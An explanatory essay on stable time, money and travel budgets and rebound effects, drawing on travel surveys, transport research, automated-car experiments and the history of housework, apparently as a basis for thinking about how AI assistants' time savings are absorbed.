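# Stable budgets of time, attention and money as a guide to AI's social effects

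## What a behavioral budget is and how it absorbs a gain

Since the 1960s, some transport researchers have predicted that when travel gets faster, a population will keep traveling for about an hour a day on average and use the extra speed to go farther. They call that hour a travel time budget. For example, a person who covers 20 km a day at 20 km/h spends 60 minutes traveling. Doubling the speed to 40 km/h would save 30 minutes a day if the distance stayed the same, but these researchers expect people, on average, to travel farther instead. The evidence for a travel time budget is much better for whole countries than for single cities or individuals.

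A behavioral budget is an amount or share of time, attention or money that a population keeps giving to an activity even as technology and income change. Researchers have looked for such budgets in housework, communication, media use, household spending and paid work. Where a budget holds, people use a faster tool to produce more or to meet higher standards, and they gain little free time. An AI assistant that cuts the drafting of a letter from an hour to fifteen minutes is such a tool. Counting the 45 minutes saved as free time assumes that the user still writes the same number of letters to the same standard.

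### How hours respond to a faster tool

Call the time cost t: the hours a person needs for one unit of a result, such as a kilometer traveled or a clean shirt. If the person obtains a quantity q, the hours spent are

H = t × q

Halving t halves H only if q stays where it was. Usually it grows, and the elasticity of demand, e, measures by how much: it is the percentage by which the quantity rises when its time cost falls by one percent. If e is the same at every level of t, then q is proportional to t^(−e) and H to t^(1−e). When t falls by a factor b, the quantity therefore grows by b^e and the hours change by b^(e−1). For the traveler whose speed doubles, b is 2:

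| Elasticity e | Distance per day | Time per day | Share of the expected 30-minute saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 km | 30 min | 0% |
| 0.5 | about 28 km | 42 min | 41% |
| 1 | 40 km | 60 min | 100% |
| 1.5 | about 57 km | 85 min | 183% |

If e = 1, the budget holds exactly and the traveler uses the whole gain to go farther. If e is below 1, the traveler keeps part of the half hour. If e is above 1, the traveler ends up with less time for other things than before the faster vehicle.

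The last column gives the rebound effect, the part of an expected saving that people lose because they use more of what has become cheaper or faster. It equals (b^e − 1)/(b − 1), which is close to e when the improvement is small. The term comes from energy economics, where researchers dispute whether a heating system that is 20% more efficient cuts energy use by 20%. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) uses the same quantity as the exponent e, which is the elasticity of demand for the service. Each 1% gain in efficiency changes energy use by (e − 1)%. If e is 0.1 for driving, a car that is 10% more efficient cuts fuel use by only 9%. If e is above one, energy use rises, which energy economists call backfire.

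Dimitropoulos and Sorrell extend the definition to time and credit the economist Mathias Binswanger with the analogy. Binswanger concluded in *Time-saving innovations and their impact on energy use* that households may save no time at all even though they constantly invest in time-saving devices. But a faster tool often costs more to buy or run, and the expense holds down demand, so a calculation based on speed alone can overstate the rebound.

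Energy economists also distinguish direct rebound, which is greater use of the service that became cheaper, from indirect rebound, where a household spends the money it saved on something else that uses energy, such as a holiday overseas. Indirect rebound is unavoidable when a household saves time, because a saved minute, unlike money, has to be used for something that same day.

### The average day and its hard limit

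The figures below, in hours, come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) and describe the average day of people aged 15 and over in 2025.

| Activity | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including 9.03 hours of sleep | 9.80 | 9.59 | 10.00 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |
| Work and work-related activities | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
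| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Purchasing goods and services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Caring for household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Education | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Organizational, civic and religious activities | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Telephone calls, mail and e-mail | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Caring for people outside the household | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Other | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
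| Total | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |

No invention changes the total in the bottom row, so any minutes a tool removes from one line must be added to another. A forecast that AI will save people time is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says which line will grow. The fixed total doesn't determine how people divide it, which varies by age and over time. Americans aged 35 to 44 averaged 4.83 hours of work and 3.89 of leisure a day, while those aged 75 and over averaged 0.26 and 7.39. Between 2015 and 2025, average time for socializing and communicating fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, and time for games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37.

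The average day also differs from almost everyone's actual day. The figure of 3.32 hours of work averages the 41.5% of people who worked on a given day, for 7.98 hours on average, with those who did not work.

Such figures come from time diaries, surveys in which people record what they did over a whole day. In the American survey, an interviewer telephones one person from each sampled household and asks what they did from 4 a.m. the day before to 4 a.m. that day, and how long each activity took. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. Half the diaries cover weekend days, to make the weekend figures reliable, and statisticians then weight the answers so that weekdays count for five sevenths of the average. Diary answers have to fit into 24 hours, unlike answers to a direct question about how long people spend on something.

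The method has limits. When someone does two things at once, the interviewer records only the main one, so a phone chat while mainly watching television isn't counted. Child care is the exception, and it suggests how much the diaries miss. Adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else. Travel has no category of its own. Coders assign each trip to its purpose, so a drive to the stadium counts as leisure. The 2025 results include no diaries for September 30 through November 11, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews, and use diaries from the rest of the quarter to represent the missing weeks.

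### Four different things that people call a budget

*TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviews more than two dozen studies and adopts a distinction from Goodwin, an earlier transport researcher. Expenditure is whatever people spend, while a budget is an allocation that "would not be influenced by policy, trends or costs." By that standard, most published budgets are expenditures found to be fairly steady. It helps to distinguish four cases, because they support different forecasts.

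Because a day always has 24 hours, gains and losses of time across activities must cancel. A forecaster can't tell from this limit alone which activities will gain or lose time.

A stable amount is a much stronger claim. The usual example is the travel time budget, under which people travel an hour a day whatever their speed. In the formula, a stable amount means e = 1, so a doubling of speed goes entirely into distance.

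A budget can also be a stable share of income, so that spending doubles when income doubles. Zahavi, an early advocate of travel budgets, held that car-owning households spend about 10 to 11% of income on travel and households without a car 3 to 5%. Even if both shares hold steady, the share for the whole population can rise as households buy their first car and move from the lower share to the higher one.

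Finally, a stable trend is a quantity that keeps moving at about the same pace, as the working week did when it shortened over many decades. A forecaster extends the trend and expects a new tool to be one more contributor to it. A slow trend is easy to mistake for a stable amount. Leisure time on games and computers grew by a little over a minute a year between 2015 and 2025, too little to stand out from one annual survey to the next, but it rose by almost half over the decade.

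### Becker's theory of time

The formula takes e as given. *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) supplied the standard account of what determines e. In its model, households want results, such as a meal, a night's sleep or an evening at the theater, rather than goods themselves, and they produce each result from market goods and their own time.

Suppose one unit of a result takes t hours and goods that cost g, and the person could earn a wage w in each of those hours. Its full price is then g + t × w. Becker combined the household's money and time constraints into one, because people can turn hours into money by working. The total full price of everything the household consumes must equal its full income, which is what it would earn if it spent every hour at paid work, plus any income from other sources.

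In this framework, a time-saving tool lowers the full price of an activity, usually by a smaller percentage than it cuts the time. Suppose a dinner needs $10 of ingredients and an hour of cooking by someone who earns $30 an hour. Its full price, including the cook's time, is $40. A device that halves the cooking time lowers that to $25, a cut of 37.5%. For small changes, e equals the elasticity of demand with respect to the full price, multiplied by time's share of that price. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite figures in which the time cost of American car travel is more than three times its running costs, so time makes up over three quarters of the two combined. For driving, then, e reaches 1 only if demand responds somewhat more than proportionally to the full price. Where time is a small part of the cost, as in heating a house today, a time saving hardly affects demand, and people keep nearly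 all of it. This is a reason to look for time budgets in activities whose cost is mostly time.

Becker also asked what happens to the whole day when consumption time becomes more productive, through supermarkets, telephones or electric razors. This has two opposing effects on working hours. Time-heavy pursuits become cheaper relative to others, which draws people toward them and away from paid work. But people are also better off and want more of everything, including goods, and at an unchanged wage they have to work more to buy them. People may therefore spend some of the time that a household appliance saves on paid work. If work and consumption grow more productive at the same rate, relative prices stay the same, and working hours stay constant only if demand for time-heavy pursuits rises in proportion to income. The theory therefore allows a constant division of the day only as a special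 case. Becker thought time-heavy pursuits had mostly been luxuries, which would shorten the working week as people grew richer.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell list several weaknesses of the model, including that it assigns each hour to one purpose and assumes people care about an hour only for what it produces. The second assumption is a serious weakness here, because some people like cooking or driving and would not want the time back.

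### Why an average might stay flat

Suppose two surveys, decades apart, both find that people spend 60 minutes a day on an activity, although the tools for it have become twice as fast. Several things could explain this, and they lead to different forecasts for the next tool.

One explanation is that demand happens to have an elasticity near 1. Goodwin described a flat average in a similar way, as the result of causes that offset each other, which implies that it lasts only as long as those causes keep their strengths. A change in money cost, such as a rise in fuel prices, would test this explanation. Ordinary demand implies that people would drive fewer kilometers and fewer minutes, whereas people attached to the hour itself would try to keep it. Large gains in speed are another test. If speed doubles, elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 turn an hour of travel into 56 and 64 minutes, a difference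 that a survey might miss. If speed rises tenfold, they turn it into 48 and 76 minutes. So a time budget that stayed stable as cars spread could still change with a tool that cuts time costs by much more.

Rising standards are a second possibility. People may want cleaner shirts rather than more of them washed, and a count of shirts will then miss what the time achieves. Becker made a similar point about money. Families with higher incomes spend much more on each child but have only slightly more children, if any. To detect rising standards, a researcher has to measure the quality of the result as well as the minutes, or hold the standard fixed and see whether the minutes fall. If the standard is social, households without the new device should also spend more time on the task as their neighbors' expectations rise.

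A stable average can also hide changes that cancel out. Older Americans have far more leisure than the middle-aged, so an aging population can keep the national average up while leisure falls within every age group. Aggregate stability means that the average stays flat even though individuals differ and change. Recalculating the average from each group's figures, using the population mix of the first survey, would reveal a shift in composition. Surveys that follow the same people over time would show whether individuals' behavior is stable.

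A budget would be most useful for forecasting if it exists because people want, or can only bear, a certain amount of an activity. Mokhtarian and Chen describe versions of this explanation in which travel is pleasant at first and then tiring, so that each person has an ideal amount and drifts back toward it. If people do want their hour of travel, those who lose a commute should add trips elsewhere. In one statistical estimate from their review, though, cutting a commute by ten minutes added about seven minutes to activities at home and less than half a minute to other travel.

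The bodily version comes from two physicists, Kölbl and Helbing, who analyzed British travel surveys for 1972 to 1998 in *Energy and Scaling Laws in Human Travel Behaviour*. They found that average daily travel time stayed roughly level within each mode of transport but differed widely between modes, from 40 minutes for walkers to 75 for car drivers and 153 for train passengers. They proposed that the constant is the energy the traveler's body uses, about 615 kJ a day, which a walker burns quickly and a train passenger slowly. Their theory needs drivers to use 8.2 kJ a minute, but the measurements they cite range from 4.2 on ordinary roads to 13.4 in rush-hour traffic, which would fit many different daily totals. The theory predicts that someone who gives up the car for the train should end up traveling about twice as long. Mokhtarian and Chen doubt the energy law because average car travel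 time has risen in a number of studies while physical activity has declined.

They also raise a simpler idea, that travel time is what remains of the 24 hours after sleep, work and meals, and that this remainder cannot vary much. If so, a change in working hours should change travel time even when speeds stay the same.

Last, travel time may look flat because of how it is surveyed. Better diaries catch more short trips, so an improvement in method can hide a real decline. The result also depends on whether the average includes people who didn't travel. If 80 people in 100 travel on a given day and the average over all 100 is 60 minutes, the average per traveler is 75, and the two averages can change differently. Zahavi found that travel time was stable per traveler but not per person, and Mokhtarian and Chen suspect that some of the reported stability reflects which result researchers chose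 to keep. The best check is a record that doesn't depend on memory. *Understanding the variability of daily travel-time expenditures using GPS trajectory data* (Gallotti, Bazzani and Rambaldi, 2015) used vehicle tracking in 24 Italian cities and found that driving time varied significantly between cities and between types of driver, although vehicle data leave out trips on foot.

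## Travel time: faster transport and longer distances

The idea of a travel time budget depends on a series of adjustments that takes years. Suppose a new bypass cuts ten minutes from the drive to work. At first people keep the same homes and jobs and have ten more minutes for other things. Within months some of them begin shopping at a larger store on the far side of town. When they next change jobs, they consider employers they used to rule out as too far away, and when they next move, they look at cheaper or bigger houses beyond the old edge of the city. Builders and retailers move out along the road too. Twenty years later the city covers more ground, the average trip is longer, and people may spend about as much time traveling as they did before the bypass opened.

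In terms of the formula H = t × q, the elasticity e is close to 0 in the first week after a road opens and climbs as people and businesses relocate. Researchers will therefore find a time saving if they compare the month before the opening with the month after, but may find none if they compare the city before the opening with the same city a generation later.

### Zahavi's 1.1 hours

Yacov Zahavi, who worked on the problem for the World Bank and the US and German transport ministries in the 1970s, gave the hour its best-known value. Planners at the time forecast traffic from the number of trips each household made. Zahavi objected that a driver who makes six trips a day in a small town may make three after moving to a big city, and it isn't clear that this driver's demand for travel has changed at all. He wanted a quantity that stayed put. In *Equilibrium between travel demand system supply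 and urban structure* (Zahavi, 1977), he proposed door-to-door travel time per traveler, which he put at about 1.1 hours a day. His main evidence over time came from two American metropolitan areas, Washington and the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St. Paul. These are his figures for people who traveled by car:

| | Hours per day | Speed (km/h) | Trips per day | Distance per day (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
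| Washington, 1955 | 1.09 | 18.8 | 3.07 | 20.5 |
| Washington, 1968 | 1.11 | 23.3 | 3.16 | 25.9 |
| Twin Cities, 1958 | 1.14 | 21.5 | 3.62 | 24.5 |
| Twin Cities, 1970 | 1.13 | 28.5 | 3.84 | 32.3 |

In the Twin Cities, speed rose by 33% and distance by 32%, while daily travel time changed by less than a minute. People made only 6% more trips, so most of the extra distance came from longer trips, with the average rising from 6.8 to 8.4 km. If the change in speed was the only cause of the change in distance, the implied elasticity of distance with respect to speed is 0.98 for the Twin Cities and 1.10 for Washington, both close to the 1 that a fixed time budget requires.

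Each speed in the table is the distance divided by the time, so the table shows only that hours stayed flat and distances grew. It doesn't separately measure how much the roads had improved. A family that moves to the suburbs for a garden will also drive farther, on emptier roads, and so raise the average speed. The figures fit both this explanation and Zahavi's.

Transit passengers in Washington behaved differently. Their speed fell from 10.7 to 10.0 km/h and their daily travel time rose from 1.27 to 1.42 hours. Zahavi argued that below about 11 km/h people spend extra time to make the minimum of two trips, out and back. Two years later, *The "UMOT" Project* (1979) replaced the constant with a curve. Average time per traveler falls as speed rises and levels off near 1.1 hours, so Zahavi's hour is closer to a minimum than to a universal constant. Slow travelers in rich countries average up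 to about 1.5 hours, and travelers in some large, fast-growing cities of poor countries average up to two. If the curve is right, someone who switches from a slow bus to a car keeps part of the time saved, and only people who already travel fast use nearly all of a further gain in speed to travel farther.

He also meant it as an average for a type of traveler. Within each group, the standard deviation was about 0.6 times the mean, or roughly 40 minutes for a group averaging 66.

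The budget did a lot of work in his model. He assumed that households try to cover as much distance as they can, because distance gives access to jobs, shops and people, and that they face two limits: T hours a day and M dollars a day, the second being the travel money budget. At speed v and a cost of c per kilometer, the distance is both T × v and M / c, so

M / T = v × c

A household looks for the speed at which its travel time and travel money run out together. Zahavi found that a household that has to rely on buses uses up its time before it has spent even half of its money. He thought this pushed such households to buy cars and, in the long run, changed the shape of cities. The approach appealed to planners because two numbers replaced a long process of fitting equations to each city's trips.

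Strambi, Meyburg and Turnquist (1983), in *Travel Time Budgets*, challenged Zahavi with his own averages. Mean travel time per motorized traveler ranged from 1.05 to 1.78 hours between income groups in Bogotá, from 1.09 to 1.52 in Santiago and from 1.14 to 1.36 in Singapore. They also noted that factors such as income seemed to have different effects in different cities, which weakens the claim that planners can apply one city's budget to another. The 1979 curve can account for some of this variation, since rich and poor travelers move at different speeds. But if the budget varies with speed, forecasters can no longer assume that gains in speed go entirely into distance.

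### From walking cities to car cities

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, argued that Zahavi's hour of daily travel had much older origins. In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), he called it an instinct. A larger territory offers more resources, but moving around in it is tiring and exposes an animal to enemies. He thought humans balanced these by travelling for an hour a day, and remarked that even prisoners serving life sentences walk for that long.

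The rest of Marchetti's argument is geometric. Someone who walks at 5 km/h for an hour in total, out and back, can reach points 2.5 km from home. A circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometers, close to the 22 he found for the average territory of a Greek village. He also noted that no large ancient city, including Rome and Persepolis, had walls more than 5 km across, and that Berlin in 1800 had a radius of 2.5 km. Berlin then grew with each faster mode of transport, from horse trams around 1860 to electric trams, subways and, after 1950, cars. By the time he wrote, its radius was about 20 km, a half-hour drive at 40 km/h. Because area grows with the square of the radius, he estimated that cars, which travel at six or seven times walking speed, expand a person's territory about fiftyfold.

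The Berlin pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Marchetti measured the size of the city and inferred travel speeds from it, without measuring how long Berliners traveled in 1800 or 1900, so the case for a constant hour rests partly on assuming the hour. His figures also describe the trip from the edge to the center. If homes cover a circle evenly, the average resident lives two thirds of the way out, which in the walking city means a round trip of 40 minutes, and many residents would have had no reason to go to the center daily. The Berlin case does support the more modest claim that a city can't easily grow beyond the distance its people can cover and return from in a day's routine, and that faster transport moves this limit outward.

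### The British series and the value of saved time

Britain has better evidence on time itself, because its National Travel Survey has asked households since the 1960s to record their trips in a seven-day diary. According to the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026), the distance people traveled per year rose from the early 1970s to the early 2000s, while the number of trips and the hours spent on them stayed broadly the same. *The Myth of Travel Time Saving* (2008), by the transport researcher David Metz, reports that average distance rose by 60% in about thirty years and car ownership more than doubled, but travel time changed little, ending at 385 hours per person per year, or just over an hour a day. Statisticians had by then reweighted the data from 1995 onward to correct for people who didn't respond. This turned a flat trend into a slightly rising one, so Metz stopped calling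 travel time "invariant" and described it as relatively conserved.

Metz then asked what had happened to the time that Britain's roads were supposed to save. Officials attributed about 80% of the monetary benefit of major road schemes to travel time savings, and the country had spent around £100 billion on roads in twenty years, yet average travel time had not fallen. Metz concluded that time savings are short-lived, because a new road shortens existing journeys at first, but travelers then use the saved time to reach more distant places. Since the number of trips also stayed flat, the gain consists of longer trips to better destinations, which he called access. He argued that in the long run people place no value on the saved time itself.

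One objection is that travel time would have risen as traffic grew if the new roads had not been built. Metz replied that annual road spending had varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion with no visible effect on the hours people spent travelling. This is weak evidence, because one year's construction adds too little to the road network to visibly change a national average.

Economists also defend the old method of valuing the minutes saved. A driver who could have kept ten minutes but uses them to reach a better shop must think the shop is worth at least ten minutes, so the value of the minutes is a safe lower estimate of the benefit. They seem to be right. Constant travel hours show how people used the gain, not that the time was worth nothing to them. Metz's argument about side effects is stronger. Longer trips mean more accidents, more emissions and higher land prices on the outskirts,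 and an appraiser who assumes that everyone keeps making the same trips will miss all of these. In one study he cites, nine new urban roads cut the accident rate per vehicle-kilometer by 18% but drew 16% more traffic, which left the number of accidents almost unchanged.

Induced traffic is the extra traffic that comes from adding road capacity. A British government advisory committee concluded in 1994 that drivers might use about half of the time they gain for more travel in the short term, and a high proportion, perhaps all, in the longer term. Metz reports that planners of a bypass around Newbury allowed for 10% induced traffic in their worst case. An evaluation five years after the bypass opened found traffic up to twice the forecast.

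The best-known estimate for the United States is in Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They compared metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and found that driving on interstate highways grew in proportion to lane length, so 10% more lane-kilometers led to about 10% more vehicle-kilometers. Cities with growing traffic also tend to get more roads, which could explain the correlation. They therefore used old maps, including a 1947 highway plan and 1898 railroad routes, to isolate differences in road building unrelated to recent traffic, and the proportional relationship held. The additional driving came from residents, trucks and people moving to the area.

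Duranton and Turner's result often appears alongside the travel time budget, but it describes a different process. In Zahavi's account, the road stays fast and people travel farther in the same time. In Duranton and Turner's, traffic fills the new lanes until they are about as congested as the old ones, so the gain in speed disappears. This can happen even if drivers aren't aiming for a fixed hour of travel, because some trips that weren't worth making on the crowded road become worth making when it clears. The extra traffic also includes freight and newcomers, whose travel doesn't show whether existing residents keep to a budget.

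### Broad averages and what lies beneath them

The widest comparison is Schafer's *Regularities in Travel Demand* (2000), which combines 26 national surveys from 11 industrialized countries with surveys of five cities in the developing world and three African villages. Average travel time was 1.09 hours per person per day, with a standard deviation of 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes. African villagers in the late 1980s and Americans in 1995 both traveled for roughly an hour a day, although the distances differed by up to a factor of ten. For travel times to stay within 15% of each other across a tenfold difference in speed, e has to lie within about 0.07 of 1. This is the best support for the budget as a broad regularity, but the societies compared differ in far more than the speed of their transport.

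Small differences in method can change these figures as much as the trends researchers look for. Leaving out walks shorter than a mile lowers the British average for 1994 to 1996 from 0.98 to 0.84 hours. When Schafer kept only the surveys with the most complete methods, the average across countries rose to 1.23 hours, or 74 minutes. *You Spend 78 Minutes Travelling Each Day, No Matter Where You Live* (Danu, 2025) reports a newer estimate of 78 minutes. Estimates of the supposed constant have risen from Zahavi's 66 minutes, even though he counted only people who traveled, which should have raised his figure.

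Averages also don't show how much travel time varies between people. Schafer's average for Americans in 1995 was 71 minutes a day, but the median person traveled for only 50 minutes, and about 7% of the population traveled for more than three hours.

Travel time trends within single countries are mixed. Dutch surveys, which used the same careful method throughout, put travel time at 1.21 hours a day in 1985, 1.25 in 1990 and 1.30 in 1995. By 1995 the survey also covered children under 12, who usually travel less, so the true rise was probably larger than the five minutes recorded. In Norway travel time fell between 1985 and 1992 even though the survey had become more thorough. Metz cites an increase in American daily travel time of about two minutes per year from 1983 to 2001. Part of that increase must come from better recording, since American surveys before 1995 asked people to recall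 their trips, and pretests showed that using a diary alone added half a trip per person per day.

Mokhtarian and Chen concluded from their review that travel time isn't constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level." It varies with income, sex, employment, car ownership and neighborhood density, among other things. Their earlier report, *A Review and Discussion of the Literature on Travel Time and Money Expenditures* (Chen and Mokhtarian, 1999), describes conflicting findings. In the San Francisco Bay Area, time per traveler rose from 1965 to 1981 and then fell until 1990. One pair of researchers found that daily travel time grew significantly in metropolitan Washington between 1968 and 1988, but that the national average was unchanged from 1954 to 1990. In a twelve-country comparison from 1972, daily travel time ranged from 39 to 90 minutes per person, which the researchers called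 a "remarkably narrow range." A range that wide may be stable enough for a rough comparison with sleep or work, but not for a transport planner, for whom 20% more driving is a serious problem.

The Twin Cities were one of Zahavi's original cases, and their travel record now extends half a century beyond his. A historical analysis published by the Minnesota Department of Transportation (2001) concluded that daily travel time per traveler changed only very slightly from 1958 to 1990, despite very large changes in land use. Levinson (2026), in *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, recovered the original 1970 survey and found a rise followed by a sharp fall among adults aged 18 to 65 on days when they worked. They traveled for 70.5 minutes in 1970, 84.0 in 1990, 89.5 in 2000, 90.7 in 2019 and 54.4 in 2023. The two analyses cover different groups of people, and survey methods changed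 from home interviews to a smartphone app. The surviving 1970 data also leave out people who stayed home all day, which makes the rise to 2019 look smaller than it was.

The drop in travel time after 2019 is evidence against the idea that people want an hour of daily travel and replace a lost commute with other trips. As more people worked from home, daily travel fell by 36 minutes and time at home rose by more than three hours. In Levinson's figures, employed people's travel on their days off also fell, from 58.5 minutes to 38.3.

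Commuting time alone looks steadier. Levinson and Wu, in *The rational locator reexamined* (2005), noted that people driving alone to work in metropolitan Washington took as long in 1988 as in 1957, although distances and congestion had both increased. They explained this without assuming a fixed travel time budget. As homes and jobs moved outward, some traffic shifted from slow city streets to faster suburban roads, and people kept their commutes tolerable by choosing homes and jobs with the journey in mind. MIT News, in *Study: Commuting times stay constant even as distances change*, described mobile phone data from five places on four continents that also suggest steady commuting times, provided that people had several ways of getting to work. But steady commuting times don't imply that total daily travel time is steady, because most trips have other purposes. In England in 2025, commuting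 accounted for 112 of the 841 trips the average person made.

Studies based on satellite tracking conflict as well. In *Travel time budgets* (2017), Stopher and colleagues used GPS records covering several days at a time over five to eight years. They reported that people spend a stable amount of time on travel, and that the average almost exactly matches the one from national surveys. Gallotti and colleagues, however, found large differences between cities in Italian vehicle data. Both findings can be right, because someone who keeps the same job and house will probably travel about as long this year as last year, while residents of different cities face different roads. But neither dataset directly tests the claim that matters for forecasting, which is that people given much faster transport will return to their old hours of travel. We can learn little from steady habits over eight years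 about how people respond to speed unless speeds changed a good deal in that time.

### England since 2019

The latest English figures, from the Department for Transport, seem at first to break with fifty years of stability. They are averages per person per year, and the last column converts the hours into minutes a day.

| Year | Trips | Miles | Hours | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 953 | 6,500 | 370 | 61 |
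| 2024 | 922 | 6,082 | 362 | 59 |
| 2025 | 841 | 5,605 | 342 | 56 |

Between 2019 and 2024, when the survey still used paper diaries, people traveled 6% fewer miles and spent 2% fewer hours traveling. This fits the older pattern, in which travel time changes less than distance. In 2025, travel time fell by 20 hours, more than twice the change over the previous five years.

In January 2025 the survey switched to a digital diary, with paper as a fallback, and 74% of households used the digital version. Other records make a real decline in travel unlikely. According to the Department for Transport's quality report on the 2025 survey, car and taxi traffic on British roads grew 2% that year and rail journeys grew 6%, while the share of adults who regularly walk or cycle to get somewhere didn't change. The drop in the diaries was also concentrated in trips that people easily forget. Shopping trips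 fell 13% and visits to friends at home fell 14%, while commuting rose 1% and trips to school and college held steady.

In *National Travel Survey 2025* (2026), Perera, Crowley and Cornick of the National Centre for Social Research, which runs the survey, tried to explain why the weekly count had fallen by 1.20 trips among people aged 16 and over. They compared 29,336 respondents from the two years and attributed 0.42 trips of the drop, or 35%, to changes in who answered and how the fieldwork went. Nearly all of that came from people filling in diaries for someone else, which became far more common with the digital version, perhaps because each person needed an email address to have their own diary. People whose diaries are completed by another household member report about three fewer trips a week. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of people who filled in their own diary fell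 from 67% to about 47%. The digital form itself made no significant difference once the researchers had allowed for the other factors.

They could not explain the other 65%, and attributed it to a mixture of unmeasured errors, chance differences between the two samples and other effects of the change in method. The evidence that nearly the whole fall comes from the survey is therefore indirect. Other counts of travel rose or held steady, and the losses are in the kinds of trips people are most likely to forget. Their calculation covers only trips, not hours or miles, but a rough check is possible. The average length and duration of recorded trips hardly changed, and 81 missing trips for 20 missing hours comes to about 15 minutes each, well below the overall average of 24 minutes, as expected if people had left out short errands. Travel time in 2025 was probably close to the 2024 figure of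 362 hours, but the survey can't confirm it.

A change of survey method can also raise the number of trips recorded. *Digitale reisedagboker i RVU 2025* (Jernbanedirektoratet, the Norwegian railway directorate, 2026) compared an app with the country's traditional survey and found that the app recorded 3.55 trips per person per day, against 2.48 in the survey. Some of the gap reflects who agreed to take part, since app users were younger, better educated and more likely to live in central areas. Even so, a change of method can add 43% to one country's trips or subtract 9% from another's, so claims that a population has kept or lost its hour of daily travel should be treated with care.

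### Automated driving

All of the cases so far concern speed. An automated car may go no faster than a human driver, but the person inside can sleep, read or work, so travel takes less effort and displaces less of what they would otherwise do. In Becker's terms, the hours needed per kilometer stay the same, but the value of what the traveler gives up for each hour falls.

A driverless car that travels at the same speed as an ordinary one separates two explanations of stable travel time that are hard to tell apart when speed rises. If people have a fixed number of hours for travel, the car should change neither their travel time nor their distance, which is time multiplied by speed. If they stop at about an hour because driving is tiring or keeps them from other things, they should travel longer and cover many more miles once that burden goes.

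Mustapha Harb and colleagues used chauffeurs to test this before self-driving cars were on sale. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), they gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service within one week. The chauffeur stood in for the automated car and could also run errands without the owner on board. The researchers tracked participants' travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Vehicle miles rose by 83% in the chauffeur week, with especially large increases in evening trips and long trips. In a larger experiment in the Sacramento region, reported in *Glimpse of the Future* (2022), 43 households had a chauffeur for one or two weeks, and vehicle miles rose by 60%.

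More than half of the Sacramento increase came from cars driving without any household member inside, for example to fetch a child or pick up shopping. These miles add to traffic but take none of the household's time, so they don't use up a travel time budget. Miles with a household member on board rose by less than 30% of the original total, and some of them replaced trips by transit, on foot or in hired cars. That rise is still evidence against a strict limit on travel hours, but the departure from the limit is much smaller than the total increase suggests.

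The exact size of the increase in travel is doubtful. The service was free, the participants knew it would end, and some probably saved up visits and errands for the week they had a driver. A chauffeur can also carry bags and watch over a passenger, which a self-driving car can't do. But the trial may also have understated the increase, because nobody moves house during a one-week trial, and the history of the car suggests that much of the extra distance eventually comes from people doing so.

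Robotaxis, which already carry paying passengers, differ from the car in these experiments because riders pay for each trip and the company decides how far the car drives empty between customers. The fare limits how far people travel even when the time is pleasant. Many riders would otherwise have taken a taxi with a driver, a bus or their own car, so growth in robotaxi rides doesn't show that people are traveling more. To find out whether robotaxis increase the time people spend traveling each day, researchers would need diaries or GPS records from the same people before and after they started using robotaxis, and from similar people who did not use them.

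## Housework: appliances, standards and digital chores

The tools of housework have changed at least as much as those of travel. In 1917 about a quarter of American homes had electricity. By 1941 more than half of households had access to a washing machine, and by 1960 about 70% had a vacuum cleaner. A woman who ran a home full time in 1965 rarely had to carry water, tend a coal fire or scrub shirts on a board, so one might expect her to have worked far fewer hours a week than her grandmother.

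The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had some fifty years earlier, although women with jobs spent less. Her early figures came from diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected with money from the Purnell Act of 1925. Thousands of women, mostly farm wives, recorded what they did around the clock for seven days. Vanek compared twelve of these diary studies with a national survey from 1965 and found an average of about 53 hours a week over the whole period.

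She also found that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women with none of them. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) reports that at least five of the researchers who ran the original studies had noticed the same thing. Because the women compared lived in the same period, changes in family life between the 1920s and the 1960s can't explain the result.

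### How machines changed who did the work

Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, offered the best-known explanation. In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), she compared advertisements and articles in American women's magazines of the 1910s and 1920s with census figures and local surveys, and concluded that the machines arrived just as housewives lost their helpers. The number of paid servants per 1,000 American households fell from about 91 in 1910 to about 58 in 1920, and unmarried daughters and aunts, who had helped without pay, were taking jobs downtown. In 1918 General Electric advertised that a vacuum cleaner, unlike a maid, would not quit or demand higher wages. A middle-class woman who bought one might clean the carpets faster than her maid had, but still spend more of her own time on them than before.

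Household technology also displaced services that families used to buy. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* describes how the electric washer put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business, and how the car replaced the grocer's delivery boy and the doctor's house call. Once most families had a car, shops and doctors could expect customers to come to them, and housewives became the family's drivers. One time-use researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

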